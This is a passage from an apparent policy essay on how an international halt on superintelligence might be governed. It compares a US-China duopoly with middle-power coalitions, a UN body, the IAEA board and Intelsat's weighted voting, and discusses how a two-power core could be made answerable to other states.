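The partnership would pool chips, data and researchers, on the model of CERN or Airbus. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That count includes people who moved to California long ago, so it measures the talent the partnership might attract more than the talent it has.

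Chips are the bigger problem. In the data that Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in October 2025, and the other G7 countries had 79,000. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and they acknowledge that in practice the chips would be American. Brookings doubts that any coalition of middle powers could come close to the superpowers' spending. New methods for training one model across several countries would help members pool their chips, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that nobody has shown the most attractive of these to work at the largest scale.

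Abecassis and colleagues leave the voting rules to the founders and want member states to oversee appointed managers who can act quickly, without long searches for consensus.

A more basic weakness of the partnership as an alternative to a duopoly is that it doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. It would add another project near the frontier, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that it wouldn't automatically be a safer one. Kenya would probably be outside it too. The partnership may be more useful as preparation for a halt, since it would give third states engineers who could inspect American and Chinese laboratories and judge what they found.

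### A United Nations body

A UN body open to every state could decide by majority, with one vote per state, or leave the main decisions to the Security Council. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares a UN-led project with one run by a group of democracies. It considers the UN version more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council.

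The United States has rejected centralised international control of AI, and a majority of states can't make it comply. Equal votes are also odd when everyone's survival is at stake, because Tuvalu would count for as much as India. But a universal body could leave the daily running of a halt to people it elects, who would report to it.

### The nuclear agency's board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, works roughly this way. Under the IAEA's statute, every member has one vote in a General Conference, while a much smaller Board of Governors makes most decisions. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects another 22 members to two-year terms, with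 a quota for every region except North America. The board currently has 35 seats.

No member of the IAEA's board has a veto. Budgets need a two-thirds majority and most other decisions a simple majority. The General Conference approves the budget and the choice of Director General, and the agency reports every year to the UN General Assembly. In 1957, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted two votes out of 23. This is an encouraging precedent for rivals sharing power with other states, although they had less to lose than they would under a halt on superintelligence, because the agency had no authority over their own weapons.

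Many states disliked the special seats. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the board, quotes India's warning in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create "a colonial situation". Egypt argued that countries claiming to be the most advanced should have to prove it. The designated seat for Africa and the Middle East went to South Africa, then under apartheid, because it had the most advanced nuclear technology. In 1961 and 1962 no African candidate won an elected seat, so the board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some members called second-class membership.

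The regional quotas also caused trouble. A state can stand for election only if it belongs to a regional group, and no group has to accept it. Kazakhstan tried for about thirty years before it got into the Far East group after a deal in 2025, and twelve members still have no group.

### Intelsat's weighted votes

The United States had much more control over Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network, based on international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%.

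Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European state had to agree. But for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, the members made most of their decisions unanimously.

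Forethought's 2026 plan adapts this model to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence and eventually superintelligence. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10% free, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders.

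The United States and all eight other founders would together have 67% of the votes, barely enough for a major decision, so even New Zealand's votes might matter. But companies and individuals may buy shares, which don't let them vote. If they bought the whole 23% and those shares didn't count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then reach the voting threshold alone, and only the need for five other founders' agreement would restrain it.

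People outside the founding group would get very little. Half of the free shares are divided equally among countries and half by population, which gives India about 1% and Kenya less than 0.1%. A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the governing board. Forethought admits that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put some international limits on the United States. The plan also leaves China out of the founding group, so it might not end the race.

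Its physical safeguards may be more useful than its voting rules, because a vote against misusing a superintelligence means much more if the losing side can't run it alone. Leaders in every founding country would have kill switches for the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could run it unless two thirds of them agreed.

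### Making a two-power core answerable

A halt needs both the United States and China, which Forethought's plan doesn't assume. But the two powers could stay at the centre of a halt and still answer to others, if they accepted six conditions:

- The council includes countries that supply the chip industry, and representatives elected by each region.
- The UN Security Council authorises any use of force against outsiders, and the council reports to the General Assembly every year.
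- The council publishes its reasons for each limit and shows the secret evidence to inspectors from third states.
- An independent panel can reopen decisions, and any state can bring a complaint to it, including one that never joined.
- The treaty sets out how other countries will share in the benefits of a superintelligence, and gives them some physical control over it.
- The two powers' special authority expires every five years unless other members renew it.

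A wider council can still act quickly if the new members get votes rather than vetoes. Suppose the council consists of the two powers, three supplier countries and ten regional representatives, and each member independently approves a justified cut in the training limit 95% of the time. If all fifteen had vetoes, the cut would pass only 46% of the time. If only the two powers had vetoes and the cut also needed five votes from the other thirteen, it would pass about 90% of the time, the same as under a duopoly. That would hold even if each of the thirteen approved only 70% of the time. As in Intelsat, the number of extra votes required could fall if members hadn't agreed after a month. Raising the limit could require nine of the thirteen votes, since delaying an increase is less dangerous than delaying a cut.

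Taiwan would make choosing the supplier countries awkward. A halt would need the help of its chipmaker TSMC, but China would never accept Taiwan as a state with a seat. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of its proposed founding group for this reason. Perhaps the council could deal with TSMC directly, though that would give a company a role that its own government couldn't have.

A supplier's importance can also fade. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Liu sees small coalitions of such countries as a way to share bargaining power more evenly. Seats for suppliers make sense while a halt depends on them, but they should probably be temporary, because neither supplying a chemical nor owning chips entitles a country to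 govern.

The regional seats would need better rules than the IAEA's. The treaty could assign every country to a region when it takes effect, so that no group could shut a state out for decades. Each region should elect its representatives, because a rule that gave Africa's seat to the state with the most compute would repeat the IAEA's mistake with South Africa.

### The options compared

The table below shows how each arrangement scores on the tests of consent, comparative benefit, integrity, accountability and inclusion. The scores are rough judgements, based on the assumptions that each arrangement works more or less as its supporters intend and that a superintelligence built in a hurry would be very dangerous.

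| Arrangement | Consent | Benefit | Integrity | Accountability | Inclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duopoly, as in the draft treaty | Weak | Fair | Fair | Weak | Weak | It could slow the race, but outsiders can't change its limits or remove its council. |
| Dominance by one state | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Everyone else depends on one government's restraint. |
| No agreement, companies decide | Fair | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Nobody has to take orders, but nobody can stop the race either. |
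| Middle-power treaty | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | It needs a fifth of humanity to start, but might not stop a determined superpower. |
| Bridge-power partnership | Good | Weak | Fair | Fair | Weak | Its members join freely, but it adds a project and halts none. |
| UN body open to all | Good | Weak | Fair | Fair | Good | Every state has a say, but the two powers could ignore it. |
| US-led project with weighted votes | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Allies get real checks on Washington, but most of humanity gets almost no say. |
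| Two-power core with the six conditions | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Both enforcers take part, and others can inspect them and end their special authority. |

Someone who thinks the danger is small would score the companies and the bridge-power partnership higher on benefit. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a high score for inclusion doesn't make up for failing to prevent a catastrophe.

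The answerable core does best, but neither power has offered to accept anything like it. This affects how the duopoly is judged, because Buchanan and Keohane count only feasible alternatives. If Washington and Beijing couldn't agree to the six conditions, the plain duopoly would look better by comparison. But if they could agree and preferred not to, their refusal would count against them, since it would be odd to let two governments make their own arrangement legitimate by rejecting every better one.

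### Starting with two and opening later

The most practical argument for a duopoly is that two governments can agree sooner than many and let others in later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could make a halt effective without every country joining.

History supports the point about speed. Intelsat's small founding group took about two years, from 1962 to 1964, to reach its interim agreements. The permanent agreements, which involved many more countries, came into force four years after negotiations opened in 1969. The IAEA began with President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and its statute took effect just over three and a half years later, in July 1957.

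The invented risks used earlier can illustrate how much risk such delays might add. The yearly chance of catastrophe was 2% in an unrestrained race, 0.5% under a duopoly and 0.3% under a wider council. Over 30 years, waiting for the wider council is safer than a permanent duopoly only if the talks take less than about three and a half years. If the duopoly would reliably hand over to the council after five years, waiting is safer only if the talks take less than about seven months. This comparison favours the duopoly because it is based on the duopoly starting at once, when the two governments have so far agreed to little more than a dialogue. It also leaves out the risk that the two powers use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

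The case for starting with two countries is fairly strong if they later open the arrangement to others. Past institutions suggest they might open part of it.

The leading nuclear states did give up some power on the IAEA's board. In 1957 designated members held 13 of the 23 seats, but by 1973 they held 12 of 34 and elected members had a majority. The agency was then taking on inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and non-nuclear states meeting in 1968 had called for a broader board. But Mayhew finds that developed countries mostly resisted or slowed further enlargement. In 1999 the General Conference approved eight more seats, which still don't exist because two thirds of the members must ratify the change. Only 68 had done so by 2025, while the number required had risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 as more countries joined. A 1997 IAEA proposal would have abolished the ten seats for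 the world's most advanced members and shared them among the regions, but they remain.

The United States gave up more in Intelsat. Its share of the votes could not exceed 40% after 1973, however much it used the satellites, and the American company that managed the system had to give up that role by 1979. The preamble to the permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) restates the principle that satellite communication should be available to all nations without discrimination. The United States made these concessions partly because the interim agreements had obliged it to call new negotiations, it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in poorer countries, and the network needed ground stations abroad.

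The UN Security Council is a less encouraging precedent. It grew from 11 seats to 15 in 1965, but the five permanent members kept their vetoes. Leading states seem to share seats fairly readily and voting power sometimes, but they rarely give up a veto. A promise to share power later means little unless it sets a date and the leading states have a reason to keep it.

Forethought's plan would require permanent arrangements within five years of the arrival of artificial general intelligence or by 2045, whichever comes first. This could be too late. The United States still needed Europe after it began launching satellites, but with a superintelligence it might need no one else. The deadline for opening a duopoly to other countries should therefore fall well before anyone is allowed to build a superintelligence.

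It also matters what happens if governments do nothing. At the IAEA, inaction preserves the leading states' position, because two thirds of the members must ratify any change. The two powers' special authority could instead expire unless two thirds of other states renewed it, so that inaction would end it. Only that authority would lapse, and the halt would continue under the wider council.

Washington and Beijing are unlikely to propose an expiry date for the treaty themselves. Forethought recommends that other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, to increase their bargaining power, and the same tactic could work with both powers. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could refuse to help enforce a halt until the treaty contained an expiry date. They would have to insist on this before signing, because under the institute's draft any later change would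 need the approval of both Washington and Beijing.
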